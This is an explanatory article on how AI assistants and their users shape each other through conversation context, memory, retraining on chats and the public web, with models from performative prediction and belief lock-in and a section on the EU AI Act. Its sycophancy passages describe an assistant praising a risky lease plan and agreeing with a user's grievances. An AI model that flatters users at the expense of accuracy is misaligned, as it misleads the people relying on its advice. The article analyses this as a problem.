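# Feedback between AI assistants and their users, and how it differs from ordinary human-machine interaction

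## How assistants and their users change each other

An AI assistant is a product, such as ChatGPT or Claude, that people talk to or give tasks to. Using one can change how people phrase requests, what they still check, and sometimes what they believe. The assistant can change as well, because the software around it stores what people type and because developers train later versions on it. A feedback loop forms when the assistant's outputs change users' behaviour and that changed behaviour then changes the assistant's later outputs. Some researchers call this process human-AI coevolution. A pocket calculator has no such loop, because it gives the same answer to the same keys however long its owner has had it.

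The model is the trained network that produces text. The assistant is the model plus a chat window, web access, filters, stored notes and anything else the company has attached. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) makes the same distinction between GPT-5, a model, and ChatGPT, a system that combines several models with other components. The model and the assistant change at different speeds, so whether an assistant "learns from you" depends a good deal on which one the speaker means.

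### From raw text to an assistant

A model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, and code that uses them to turn text into more text. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, developers run enormous amounts of text through the model and have it predict what comes next. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* gives the example of a sentence that breaks off after "Instead of turning left, she turned". The model's early predictions are close to random. Training repeatedly makes small adjustments to the weights until the model rates plausible words ("right", "around", "back") as more likely than others.

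A newly pretrained network continues text, which is not quite the same as answering a user. Developers therefore train it further on example replies written by people or existing models, a step called supervised fine-tuning. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes replies to a prompt, each reply gets a score called the reward signal, and the training procedure shifts the weights to make high-scoring replies more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. A program can often check answers in mathematics or code, but for other tasks the score has to come from a person's judgement or a substitute for it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists what the company tries to take into account, including whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it.

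After training, a model's weights normally stay fixed while people use it. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes the usual sequence as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy, with any further learning left for the next version.

*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) treats the conversation so far (*x*), the assistant's reply (*y*) and the user's next message (*o*) as one interaction. The model draws its reply from a probability distribution, π_θ(*y* | *x*), where θ stands for the model's weights. People's use of the model can therefore alter its replies by changing either the input text, *x*, or the weights, θ.

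### Four routes into the assistant

Take an invented user, Nadia, who runs a small housing charity and has started drafting grant applications with an assistant.

Nadia's first draft comes back long and full of jargon. She types "shorter, and say it the way a tenant would", and a few seconds later the next draft is better. The software gives the model the conversation so far at each turn, and that now includes her complaint. This is in-context adaptation, a change in an assistant's replies that comes from the current conversation or from stored memory, with the model's weights unchanged. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) points out that the improvement disappears once the feedback is no longer in the model's context, so the jargon will probably return if Nadia opens a new conversation the next morning.

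Memory extends the same mechanism over days and months. The product condenses earlier conversations into a profile of the user and, as *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* describes, inserts it into the model's input at the start of each new conversation. In the notation above, memory adds old material to *x*. The first version of ChatGPT's memory, from April 2024, mostly stored what people told it to store. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes the later approach, in which a background process reads past chats, writes its own summary and revises it over time, so that "going to Singapore in July" is later recorded as a past trip. Suppose Nadia mentions in March that her charity houses families with small children. When she asks for fundraising ideas in June, the assistant suggests an afternoon event with a crèche, though she didn't mention children this time.

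A user can inspect and correct only some of the text an assistant stores from past chats. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a memory saved from it, and the list of sources below a reply may omit some of what shaped the reply. Still, someone can find and remove stored text. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative contrasts this with a harmful pattern in a model's weights, which nobody yet knows how to remove reliably.

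Changing the weights takes retraining, and Nadia supplies material for that all day without thinking about it. She presses thumbs-up on an encouraging reply and thumbs-down on one that questioned her budget. She keeps half of a draft and rewrites the rest. Messages, ratings, edits, follow-up complaints and accepted or rejected outputs all count as interaction data, and little of it reflects careful judgement. *The User-In-Context Framework* (Fabes, Martin and Costanzo, 2026) separates explicit signals, such as ratings and settings, from implicit ones, such as the topics a person avoids, the phrasings they accept and the moment they give up and leave. *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (2026) describes user feedback as cheap, plentiful, rich in context and potentially more representative than the judgements of trained annotators, which makes it attractive to developers.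 According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, ChatGPT improves by further training on people's conversations unless they opt out.

Such data is hard to interpret, though. "Shorter" might mean that Nadia likes short replies, that grant applications should be short, or only that this one exceeded the word limit. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* treats the central problem as deciding what a developer should learn from a message and when that lesson should apply. Some messages don't justify any lasting change.

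The delay between collecting data from users and updating a model with it varies widely. OpenAI counted five major updates to its GPT-4o model in ChatGPT in about a year, which puts the delay at months. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes a coding model for which Cursor, a code-editor company, can release new weights as often as every five hours. Cursor says that releasing a version of Tab, its code-suggestion model, and collecting data for the next training step takes 1.5 to 2 hours. Even at that speed, the model changes only with each release. Developers may also use data long after collecting it. Anthropic, which makes Claude, has a five-year retention period for chats that users allow it to train on and for feedback they submit.

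The slowest route is through the public web. Nadia's charity publishes a guide for tenants, most of which the assistant drafted. A crawler may collect it, and a later model may then train on it. OpenAI says that public pages, forums and blog posts can enter its training data. Nadia's opt-out covers her chats but not the guide, so the website's owner would have to block the crawler. A reasonable guess for the delay is a year or more, since the text has to go online, be collected and filtered, and wait for a pretraining run that lasts weeks or months. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) warns that errors could compound along this route as each generation of models learns mistakes from the one before. It adds that AI can also influence training data through the people developers pay to label it, who may hand the job to another AI model or may have picked up habits from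 using one.

### Whose replies change

In-context adaptation and memory mostly affect only Nadia's own account. Retraining and the web route also affect other users, because a company typically serves the same model to many people. Pooled learning means training one model on many users' data, so that one person's behaviour affects the replies others get. Nadia's single thumbs-up has almost no effect. But if a million people reward encouragement, a beekeeper who has never rated a reply and who opted out on the first day also gets a more encouraging assistant, because opting out removes only the beekeeper's own data from training.

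Private and pooled data overlap somewhat. If a personal user has left the relevant setting on, OpenAI may use remembered information as well as chats to improve its models, so a note saved as personal context can become training data. A pool can also be smaller than the whole public. Jackson and colleagues mention tailoring their model to particular organisations, in which case mainly an employee's coworkers would shape that employee's assistant.

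Pooling also complicates the account given by Fabes and colleagues, which puts the user and a personalised chatbot together at the centre, each adapting to the other, and places model updates in an outer ring of forces "authored entirely by others". This account fits memory well but retraining less well, because users, including Nadia, help author any update built partly on ratings and logs, even if her share is too small to find.

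### What changes in the user

User adaptation is a lasting change in a person's requests, habits, skills or beliefs that comes from using an assistant. It doesn't include brief reactions, such as being amused by a reply for a minute.

A user's wording probably changes first. Within a week or so, she might open every request with "the way a tenant would say it" because it worked the first time. Fabes and colleagues describe users learning which phrasings get useful replies and how to work around a chatbot's limits. Her reliance on the assistant grows more slowly. In the first month she checks every figure in a draft, and by spring she checks only the totals. That may be sensible if the figures are nearly always right, but it becomes what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls automation bias when she trusts the output without enough scrutiny.

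Skill could improve or decline. After a year of drafting with the assistant, Nadia may find a blank page harder to face, or she may have learned from two hundred drafts how a good application fits together. Beliefs can change quickly or slowly. She might change her mind about a funder in one conversation, or come to believe over many months that funders dislike paying for running costs, mainly because the assistant keeps writing as though they do. Nadia and these timings are invented. Fabes and colleagues say only that users adapt over longer periods and that fixed routines need sustained use. All four changes begin in one person but can spread to others, as when Nadia gives her stock prompts to a colleague or repeats her view about running costs at a meeting.

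Sycophancy, an assistant's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice, can directly affect what the user believes. If Nadia has a one-year grant and asks whether to sign a five-year lease on a second building, a sycophantic reply would call the plan bold and offer to draft the announcement instead of pointing out that the money runs out four years before the lease does. Sycophancy can also occur without praise. OpenAI's description includes validating doubts and fuelling anger, so if Nadia is convinced that her trustees are against her, a reply that eagerly agrees is sycophantic too.

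### When influence becomes a loop

One-way influence is common and easy to mistake for a loop. If Nadia has switched off memory and opted out of training, she may still adopt the assistant's view of funders, but after the conversation ends, her new view is unlikely to reach the assistant unless she publishes it. With memory on, she might correct the charity's postcode in the assistant's memory and carry on as before. Even if both changes happened in the same week, they would not form a loop, because her opinion of funders has nothing to do with the postcode.

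A feedback loop requires that the assistant changes its users, that the users change the assistant, and that the changed behaviour feeds the next round. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes a version of this condition for retraining, in which a model's predictions affect its environment and thereby change the input to future training. Flattery could create such a loop. If an assistant is slightly too encouraging, a user may come to expect encouragement after some months and give a thumbs-down to a critical reply that she would have welcomed earlier. Her rating, along with many like it, enters the reward signal. The next version is then more encouraging, and users get used to that level of encouragement.

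Suppose instead that Nadia always liked praise. Her ratings make the next version of the model just as flattering, but the assistant has not changed her taste. The influence runs only from user to model. The two cases differ in whether her later ratings would have been different if the earlier replies had been different. The company's logs could look identical in both cases, so logs alone are rarely enough to tell which one occurred.

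Feedback loops can form without retraining, even with only one user and one account. Within one conversation, an encouraging reply can lead a user to stop asking whether to sign a lease and ask only how to announce it, and the next reply builds on that. With memory, the pattern can continue in conversations the following week. In a conceptual proposal, Fabes and colleagues suggest that flattery can set up a loop in which a user's confidence grows while accuracy does not.

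Feedback between an assistant and its users can occur even if no one's preferences change. *When Predictions Shape Reality* describes a sampling loop, in which a system's decisions change the relative size of the groups that supply its training data. In extreme cases, a group disappears from the data altogether. For example, people who dislike flattery could stop using an assistant. The remaining ratings would then favour flattery more strongly, and the next version would drive away a few more of the people who dislike it.

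How automatic the feedback is depends on its route. *Characterizing and modeling harms from interactions with design patterns in AI interfaces* (Ibrahim, Rocher and Valdivia, 2024) describes feedback loops that shape outcomes without further involvement from a system's developers, such as a social media feed that promotes whatever people engage with. Loops through conversation and memory work roughly this way. Retraining usually involves many decisions by the company, which chooses the data, sets the weight of each reward signal and tests the result before release. If a company stopped training on ratings and chats, Nadia would still like encouragement as much as before, but her preference would no longer affect the beekeeper through retraining.

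## What separates the loop from ordinary human-machine interaction

In ordinary human-machine interaction, using a machine may change the person a great deal, but it does not change the rules by which the machine responds. Researchers in human factors, the field that studies how people work with equipment, were measuring these changes in people decades before chatbots existed, and much of what happens to an assistant's users also happened to pilots and plant operators. The feedback between assistants and users must therefore differ in what happens to the machine.

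### How people adapt to a fixed machine

*Mathematical Models of Human Pilot Behavior* (McRuer and Krendel, 1974) describes tests in which a professional instructor pilot used a small, stiff stick to try to keep a simulated vehicle on a target that wandered unpredictably. The pilot's screen showed only the error, the gap between the vehicle and the target. The tests varied how the vehicle responded to the stick.

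In one setup, the stick's position set the vehicle's speed, much as a steering wheel sets how fast a car's heading changes. The pilot's movements were roughly a scaled copy of the error, delayed by 0.14 seconds. When the stick instead set the vehicle's acceleration, the pilot responded mainly to how fast the error was changing, and the delay rose to 0.43 seconds. A less practised person, given a vehicle that copied the stick's movements, responded to the error accumulated over time.

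These look like three different ways of steering, but one formula roughly covers them all:

*Y*_p × *Y*_c ≈ ω_c e^(−τ*s*) / *s*

The left side multiplies the pilot's response to the error (*Y*_p) by the vehicle's response to the stick (*Y*_c). On the right, τ is the delay, ω_c sets how strongly the pair corrects an error, and dividing by *s* stands for adding up over time. So the vehicle moves at a speed proportional to the error the pilot saw τ seconds ago. If engineers change *Y*_c, only the pilot adapts, changing *Y*_p until the product has about the same form again, though τ and ω_c may differ.

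Such measurements need a machine whose behaviour stays constant. McRuer and Krendel note that the easiest cases to describe mathematically involve a machine with constant characteristics and an operator who has practised until performance is steady. An assistant that has memory or is frequently retrained keeps changing, and its users are often still learning too, which is one reason it is hard to tell which of them caused what.

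Control engineers also describe the pilot and the aircraft as a feedback loop. The pilot sees an error, moves the stick, changes the aircraft's path and sees a new error. So a cycle of action and response is not unique to AI assistants and their users. The aircraft will respond to the stick tomorrow as it did today, regardless of how someone flies it in between.

People also adapt over months and years, often in ways that nobody intended. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes industrial plant operators who once ran a process by hand and now watch a computer run it. An experienced operator brings the process to a new level smoothly, with few actions, while a beginner makes it swing back and forth around the target. Skills fade without use, so an operator who has only watched for a long time may be a beginner again. But operators usually have to take over when something has gone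 wrong, which takes more skill than usual.

*The ironies of 'human factors'* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) explains that Bainbridge used "irony" to mean a solution that makes a problem bigger. For example, the most successful automation may need the most operator training, because its operators get the least practice. Bainbridge also reported a concern that automated plants relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations of operators would lack those skills.

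None of this requires a machine that learns. If Nadia, the invented charity manager, finds a blank page harder to face after a year with an assistant, Bainbridge's argument applies to her whether or not the model's weights ever changed. Evidence that assistants weaken people's skills therefore covers only half of the loop, the assistant's effect on the user.

Ordinary human-machine interaction is usually described by contrasting machines that follow fixed rules with machines that learn. Xu (2025), in *Human-Centered Human-AI Interaction (HC-HAII)*, places washing machines, elevators and production lines in the first group and self-driving cars, intelligent robots and decision-making systems in the second, while conceding that current AI does not yet have all the features listed for it. This contrast treats being intelligent and changing through use as a single property, but a machine can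 have one without the other. A language model with frozen weights is far more capable than an elevator and much harder to predict, but using it does not change its weights. A spell-checker with a personal dictionary has almost no intelligence but changes with use.

### Five things that AI magnifies

Pedreschi, Pappalardo and colleagues (2023), in *Human-AI Coevolution*, define coevolution as a process in which humans and AI algorithms continuously influence each other. They put a training loop at its centre, in which users' choices become training data, the trained system influences later choices, and those choices enter the next round of training. They concede that people and technology have always shaped each other, as with the printing press, radio and television, and that librarians and friends gave recommendations long before algorithms did. But they claim that AI has magnified at least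 five aspects of the process: pervasiveness, persuasiveness, traceability, speed and complexity. The journal version (2025) keeps the list and adds that AI has magnified all five at the same time.

They make this argument mainly about recommenders, systems that suggest items or content, such as the next video or the fastest route. Their definition is broad enough to include generative AI, but they focus on recommenders on very large online platforms. In the journal version, they say that AI built for one-to-one use, such as medical diagnosis tools and educational tutors, did not yet have the same widespread influence but could in time.

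Wide use multiplies the effects of a feedback loop but does not create one. Nearly every online platform has a recommender, but the QWERTY keyboard is nearly everywhere too, and typing on it does not rearrange the keys. A loop can also exist with a single user whose assistant has memory switched on.

Accurate recommendations are not necessarily persuasive. Pedreschi and colleagues reason that data on individual choices lets recommenders capture people's preferences more accurately, and that this makes the suggestions highly persuasive. But a music service that correctly predicts the song a listener would have picked anyway has not persuaded the listener. A feedback loop requires the recommender to change people's tastes, and accuracy about their existing tastes does not show that it can. The case that a chat assistant persuades its users can rest on more than accuracy, since the assistant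 can give reasons and answer objections.

Traceability comes closest to a structural difference. Platforms keep a lasting record of what they suggested and what people then chose, and without one a company would have nothing to retrain on. But a record alone is not enough, since a flight recorder logs a pilot's actions and the aircraft is not retrained on them. An assistant's logs are in one way richer than a recommender's, because they contain both the reply and the user's written reaction to it. They also miss a lot. If Nadia signs a lease the week after discussing it with an assistant, the log probably ends before the signing. The full record is also mostly available only to the company. Pedreschi and colleagues point out that the data available to researchers typically show what users chose but not the recommendations that came just before.

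"Speed" can mean how quickly a system produces suggestions or how quickly its rules change. An autopilot is fast in the first sense. Pedreschi and colleagues connect the second to retraining with little or no human oversight, but they also write that there is no information about how often platforms retrain their recommenders, so this part of the claim has little support. Among assistants, the pace of rule changes varies from hours to months.

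By complexity, Pedreschi and colleagues mean the huge number of interactions between users and products. This complexity makes a loop hard to predict, but a simple loop can also do damage. They describe a simulation in which a program sends police officers each day to the districts with the highest predicted crime. The officers find crime where they are, the program adds those crimes to its data, and it sends still more officers to the same places. In the long run, the simulated distribution of crime looks nothing like the historical one. The researchers behind the simulation used urn models, which are among the simplest in probability theory. In these models, a ball is drawn from an urn and put back with another of the same colour. To fix the problem, the researchers proposed lowering a district's chance of receiving officers as the program takes in crimes that officers discovered there.

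All five aspects come in degrees, with no obvious cut-off. They are more useful for judging how much a loop matters once someone has shown that it exists. Pedreschi and colleagues come closest to discussing chat assistants in a footnote, where they describe training on human feedback as a distinct loop in which people's feedback shapes the next generation of models, which then influences people's future feedback.

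### How chat assistants differ from recommenders

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) write in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that recommenders optimise for each user individually, while today's language models mostly optimise for all users together. Critics have blamed personalised feeds for polarisation, because a feed can keep showing people a single agreeable view. A model trained on everyone's preferences might instead pull a whole population towards the same beliefs and, in the extreme case, into lock-in, where new evidence no longer corrects those beliefs. Qiu and colleagues do not think personalising the model would solve this, because it would only replace one large echo chamber with many small ones, possibly one per user.

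The evidence for the recommender half of this comparison is mixed. Qiu and colleagues cite randomised trials, observational studies and simulations that found echo chambers, but also studies with opposing findings, and they say systematic reviews have yet to reach a definite conclusion.

The contrast also conflates whose data a system learns from with whom its output is tailored to. An online shop that tells customers what other buyers of an item also bought learns from everybody, but it can still show each customer a different page. According to Pedreschi and colleagues, such a recommender may increase the variety of what each person buys while reducing the variety of what customers buy overall, because it steers many people to the same popular products. So a system can tailor its output to individuals and still make them more alike. Chat assistants have been moving toward individual tailoring.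 An assistant that has memory and is also retrained on chats learns from all its users and adapts to each one, so the distinction that Qiu and colleagues draw holds best for the model's weights.

An assistant's ability to create new content may matter more than how closely its output fits the user. A recommender picks from things that already exist, so it can't show Nadia a video praising her plan to lease a second building unless someone has made one. An assistant can write that praise in a few seconds, using the details she has just typed.

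### Six questions to ask of a machine

The following questions sort machines by structure, not degree. They are a synthesis rather than an established test, and some answers are judgement calls.

- Does use change the machine's rules? Suppose someone makes the same request in the same circumstances before and after a period of use. If the response differs because of that use, the rules have changed in the sense meant here, whether the change is in the weights or in stored text.
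- Does the change persist after the session ends?
- Do the machine's outputs change the user in a lasting way?
- Does the changed user supply the next data? In a loop, what the machine adapts to comes partly from people whom its earlier outputs have already changed.
- Does the machine's training or tuning reward user approval, such as ratings, clicks or continued use?
- Does the machine pool learning, so that one person's behaviour affects what others get?

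| Machine | Use changes its rules | Change persists | Outputs change the user | Changed user supplies next data | Rewards approval | Pools learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat with a manual dial | No | No | Barely | No | No | No |
| Conventional autopilot | No | No | Yes, skills can fade | No | No | No |
| Spell-checker with a personal dictionary | Yes, by added words | Yes | Slightly | Rarely | No | No |
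| Co-adaptive brain-computer interface | Yes | Usually, until the next recalibration | Yes | Yes | Usually not, it rewards accuracy | Usually not |
| Recommender | Yes | Yes | Often, though how much is disputed | Yes | Usually, through clicks, viewing or purchases | Usually |
| Frozen chatbot without memory | Only within a conversation | No | Can do | Only within a conversation | Not after release | No |
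| Chatbot with memory | Yes, through stored text | Yes, until someone deletes or revises it | Can do | Yes | Not directly | No |
| Chatbot retrained on chats | Yes, through new weights | Yes, into later versions | Can do | Yes | Often, if ratings enter the reward signal | Yes |

The autopilot fits the pattern that worried Bainbridge, in which the interaction changes the person a lot and the machine not at all. The spell-checker is nearly the reverse. If Nadia adds "accomodation" to her dictionary by mistake, the program stops flagging it and she goes on misspelling the word for years. Her habit hardens, but after she adds the word, she and the program have little further effect on each other.

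A brain-computer interface turns measurements of brain activity into commands, such as moving a cursor. In a co-adaptive interface, the user practises producing signals that the program, called a decoder, can read, while the decoder adjusts to that user's signals. This is a complete and helpful loop, because better signals give the decoder better data, and a better decoder makes practice more rewarding.

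A frozen chatbot's loop ends with the conversation, although approval may well have shaped its weights before release, when developers scored its replies.

A loop can do without approval or pooling. Approval influences which way the loop tends to go, and pooling determines who else it reaches.

A feedback loop can form even when the machine's rules stay the same. Pedreschi and colleagues recount that in 2017, navigation apps sent drivers off congested highways and onto the narrow, hilly streets of Leonia, a small town in New Jersey, until residents could not get out of their driveways. A route-finding program can cause this without learning anything, because its recommendations change the traffic, which then changes its next recommendations. The public web could create a similar loop for assistants. If a chatbot with fixed weights searches the web and finds pages that its own users wrote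 with its help, those pages change its answers.

### Whether any of this is new

A sceptic could use the table to argue that AI assistants don't deserve special attention. The brain-computer interface already has a full loop, and recommenders have nearly the same entries in the table as a chatbot retrained on chats. Search engines are another precedent. People learn what to type, and a search engine can learn from what they click, which then affects the results strangers get.

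Research on mutual adaptation is also old. In *Socioduality*, Çögenli (2026) credits cybernetics, the study of feedback and control that Norbert Wiener set out in 1948, with the idea that outputs can return and alter later activity. Çögenli also cites work on robots and people who adapt to each other, and a study in which human experts and machine-learning models learned from each other's feedback over several cycles.

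Bainbridge discussed adaptive computers in 1983. The engineer William Rouse had suggested that a computer might identify which type of skill an operator was using and change its displays to suit. Bainbridge noted that Rouse did not say how, and that nobody knew how much such changes would confuse operators who had not asked for them. In an experiment by Chu and Rouse, the computer took over decisions when one other task was waiting if the operator was controlling by hand, or three if an autopilot was on. The computer adapted to the operator from moment to moment, but its rule for doing so stayed the same throughout the experiment.

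Even the slow kind of feedback, in which use changes later versions of a product, has a precedent. Xu writes that after the Second World War the emphasis shifted from training people to fit machines to designing machines to fit people. If drivers complain about a badly placed switch, an engineer at the carmaker reads the complaints and decides where the new switch should go. When a company retrains an AI model, people choose the data and the reward signal, but the training procedure works out the changes to the weights. The model can therefore learn something from its users that nobody at the company decided to teach it.

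Based on these comparisons, I think the best reply to the sceptic is about how anyone would notice that the adaptation had gone wrong.

With a brain-computer interface, the cursor either reaches the target or misses it, so improvement can be measured however much the user and the decoder change. When an assistant's training rewards approval, its earlier outputs may have changed the person who judges the result. If an assistant has led people to expect encouragement, their ratings will favour encouragement, and the ratings will show no sign of a mistake.

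How well this reply works depends on the assistant. Software tests can check code regardless of how the programmer feels about it, so a coding assistant can have something like the cursor's target. Advice about a lease can also be checked, but only years later, when the money runs out, and the result probably never reaches the rating.

The reply is weaker against search engines and recommenders, because a click is also a kind of approval. Assistants differ from these systems only in degree. An assistant writes the answer itself, on almost any subject, and that one answer can replace a page of competing results. This difference could matter a lot in practice, but it doesn't make the retrained chatbot a new kind of machine.

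### Feedback loops in the EU AI Act

Article 15(4) of the EU AI Act regulates one version of the loop, in high-risk AI systems that continue to learn after they go on the market or into service. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, developers must remove or minimize the risk that biased outputs will affect later inputs, and must address any such feedback loops with appropriate mitigation measures.

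High-risk uses include deciding university admissions and assessing creditworthiness. Suppose a bank's system keeps learning from the loans it approves. If it wrongly rejects most applicants from one district, its next round of data won't show that they would have repaid, so the error won't be corrected. Article 15(4) fits that case well. Nadia's use of a chat assistant to draft grant applications would ordinarily fall outside it, because drafting is not a high-risk use.

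The provision's wording also leaves some room for argument about how it applies to assistants. "Continue to learn" clearly describes a system whose weights update during use. It is less clear whether the phrase covers a model that stays frozen between releases, or a system whose weights never change but whose stored memories grow. The provision addresses biased outputs that return as inputs. It does not mention user approval or pooled learning, and a lawyer could dispute whether flattery counts as bias.

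The duty does not apply yet. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) page, entered into force on 27 July 2026. It postponed the high-risk rules but did not change the wording of Article 15(4). The article now applies from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the EU product laws listed in Annex I.

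Systems on the market before the relevant date generally come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards, although high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. For a system that is retrained every few months, whether the rules apply will depend largely on whether retraining counts as a significant change.

The same regulation added Article 4a, which extends beyond high-risk systems. It allows providers and deployers of other AI systems to process sensitive personal data, under strict conditions, to detect and correct biases that could harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. It specifically mentions cases where outputs influence later inputs. The article permits this processing but does not require anyone to look for such biases.

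## Mathematical models of the loop

Researchers who model the loop mathematically assume rules for how users respond to an assistant and how the assistant learns from users, rather than observing either. They then work out what happens when the two rules interact. The results are reliable only if the assumed rules are accurate, but the exercise can show which quantities determine the outcome. The most useful quantity is usually the loop gain, the factor by which a change grows or shrinks in one trip round the loop. A change keeps growing if the gain is above one and dies out if it is below one.

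### When a model changes its own data

Standard machine learning treats the data as fixed while a developer looks for the model that fits them best. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, let the data depend on the model instead. If a bank predicts that an applicant will default and therefore charges a high interest rate, the high rate makes default more likely. They write θ for the model's parameters and D(θ) for the distribution of data that people produce once that model is in use. Retraining then follows this rule:

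θ_(t+1) = the θ with the lowest average error on data from D(θ_t)

Each new model fits the world that the previous model helped to create.

Whether this process settles depends on how strongly people react. D is "ε-sensitive" if changing the model by some amount never shifts the data by more than ε times that amount. The shift is the "earth mover's distance" between the old and new distributions, which is the least work needed to turn one into the other if both were piles of soil. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a single point if ε < γ/β, where β is the maximum rate at which the slope of the error can change as the model or the data change, and γ is the minimum curvature of the error as a function of the model. For squared error, β and γ are equal, so the condition is ε < 1.

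As an invented example, let θ be how much an assistant agrees with its users, on an arbitrary scale. Suppose that users' preferred level of agreement is 1 + εθ, and that each new model sets θ to whatever users now prefer. The 1 is what they would want from an assistant that never agreed with them, and ε is how far the agreement they receive raises the agreement they want. Starting from θ = 0:

| Retraining rounds | θ when ε = 0.5 | θ when ε = 1.1 |
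|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 3.31 |
| 4 | 1.875 | 4.64 |
| 10 | 1.998 | 15.9 |
| 20 | 2.000 | 57.3 |

The loop gain here is ε. If ε is 0.5, each step is half the size of the previous one, and θ settles at 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2. If ε is 1.1, each step is 10% larger than the previous one, and θ grows without limit. Real users would presumably tire of a servile assistant eventually, so the linear formula can't hold forever.

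Retraining can also fail by oscillating. In an example from Perdomo and colleagues, the outcome is 0 when θ is at least ½ and 1 otherwise, so retraining alternates between 1 and 0 indefinitely, although ½ would give the lowest error. An assistant would alternate in a similar way if its users wanted bluntness whenever it flattered them and flattery whenever it was blunt.

A stable point is a model that retraining leaves unchanged. It is not necessarily the best point, which is the model with the lowest error on the data it brings about. In the agreement example, with squared error and a constant spread of preferences, both points are at 2. They differ in another of Perdomo and colleagues' examples, in which predictions influence a biased coin. Let *X* be +1 or −1, let the chance of heads be ½ + 0.1*X* + 0.2θ*X*, and let the model predict ½ + θ*X*. Retraining settles at θ = 0.1/(1 − 0.2) =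 0.125, but the lowest error is at θ = 0.1/(1 − 0.4), about 0.167. The model at 0.167 overstates the coin's bias but has a lower error because its predictions make the coin more lopsided and therefore easier to predict.

The gap between stable and best points can be much larger than that. *Performative Prediction* bounds it only under extra conditions on the error, and *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which retraining converges to the model with the highest error of all. "Best" here also means only that the error is lowest. At θ = 2, the assistant agrees twice as much as people would have wanted if it had never agreed, but it matches their current preferences as closely as any model could, so a company that tracked only this match would see nothing wrong.

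Hardt (2026) proved in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* that retraining can settle however strong the feedback is, provided that some part of the target does not depend on the model and the developer penalises large predictions. In the agreement example, the fixed part is the constant 1. A penalty of strength δ changes the rule to θ_(t+1) = (1 + εθ_t)/(1 + δ). With ε = 1.1 and δ = 0.5, the gain falls to about 0.73 and θ settles at 2.5. With δ = 2.2, θ settles at about 0.48, which is less agreement than users originally wanted.

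The penalty controls the loop, but the developer's choice of penalty then largely sets the level. Hardt guarantees the "direction" of the fixed part, meaning the relative sizes of the predictions across different cases. That is useful for ranking videos by quality, but it is little help in deciding how much flattery an assistant should offer overall. The guarantee also weakens if feedback is stronger on some subjects than on others. Suppose users start with the same taste for agreement about recipes and about relationships, but ε is 0.1 for recipes and 0.9 for relationships. Without a penalty, the assistant ends up at 1.1 on recipes and 10 on relationships.

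Some loops degrade a model even if its users don't change. Model collapse is the progressive loss of quality when developers train each generation of models on the output of earlier ones. Suppose one sentence in a thousand contains a rare expression. A random sample of a thousand sentences will miss it about 37 percent of the time. A model trained on a sample without it may never produce it, in which case the next generation's data will lack it too. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) lists such sampling error alongside errors from imperfect training and from models that can't represent the true distribution. It describes collapse as inevitable when developers train on synthetic data alone. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) found that collapse no longer occurs if synthetic data accumulate alongside the real data instead of replacing them, but *A Closer Look at Model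 Collapse* (2025) cites work arguing that accumulation only delays it. Total replacement is probably the least realistic case, since developers have little reason to discard their old human-written text.

### How one piece of evidence becomes many

The lock-in model of Qiu and colleagues describes changes in people's beliefs. One assistant and a group of users, *N* agents in all, try to estimate a fixed unknown number μ. The model has four components.

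The first is private evidence. In each round, every agent measures μ with random noise of variance σ². After *t* rounds, agent *i* has a private belief whose mean, μ̂_i, is the average of its own measurements. The precision of that belief (a measure of certainty, equal to one divided by its variance) is *p*_i = *t*/σ².

Agents also hear from one another, which gives each of them an aggregate belief with mean ν̂_i and precision *q*_i. When two estimates are independent, Bayes' theorem says to add their precisions and to weight their means by precision. If agent *i* listens to agent *j* with trust *w*, then:

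*q*_i = *p*_i + *w* *q*_j

ν̂_i = (*p*_i μ̂_i + *w* *q*_j ν̂_j) / (*p*_i + *w* *q*_j)

The values for *j* come from the previous round. A trust of 0 means ignoring the other agent, 1 means accepting its stated certainty in full, and a value in between means discounting that certainty.

A trust matrix, **W**, records who listens to whom. With one assistant and two users it looks like this, where each row shows how much that agent trusts the others:

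| | Assistant | User 1 | User 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 0 | λ1 | λ1 |
| User 1 | λ2 | 0 | 0 |
| User 2 | λ2 | 0 | 0 |

The assistant's trust in each user, λ1, represents how strongly training on users' preferences shapes the assistant. Users' trust in the assistant is λ2, and users do not talk to each other.

The last ingredient is that users mistakenly add the assistant's report to their own evidence as though it were independent, when the assistant has learned from them. Suppose Nadia has one rejection letter suggesting that funders dislike paying for running costs. She tells an assistant that has no evidence of its own and trusts her fully. When it repeats the point, she adds it to her letter and counts two pieces of evidence. She tells the assistant she is now more certain, hears that certainty back, adds her letter again and counts three, though she still has only one letter.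 According to Qiu and colleagues, developers make the corresponding mistake when they treat users' preferences as a source of truth that the model has not influenced.

The loop gain is the total certainty returned to the group when one user's certainty rises by one unit. That unit adds λ1 to the assistant's certainty, and the assistant passes λ2 times that amount to each of the *N* − 1 users. The gain is therefore (*N* − 1)λ1λ2, and the threshold for lock-in is (*N* − 1)λ1λ2 = 1.

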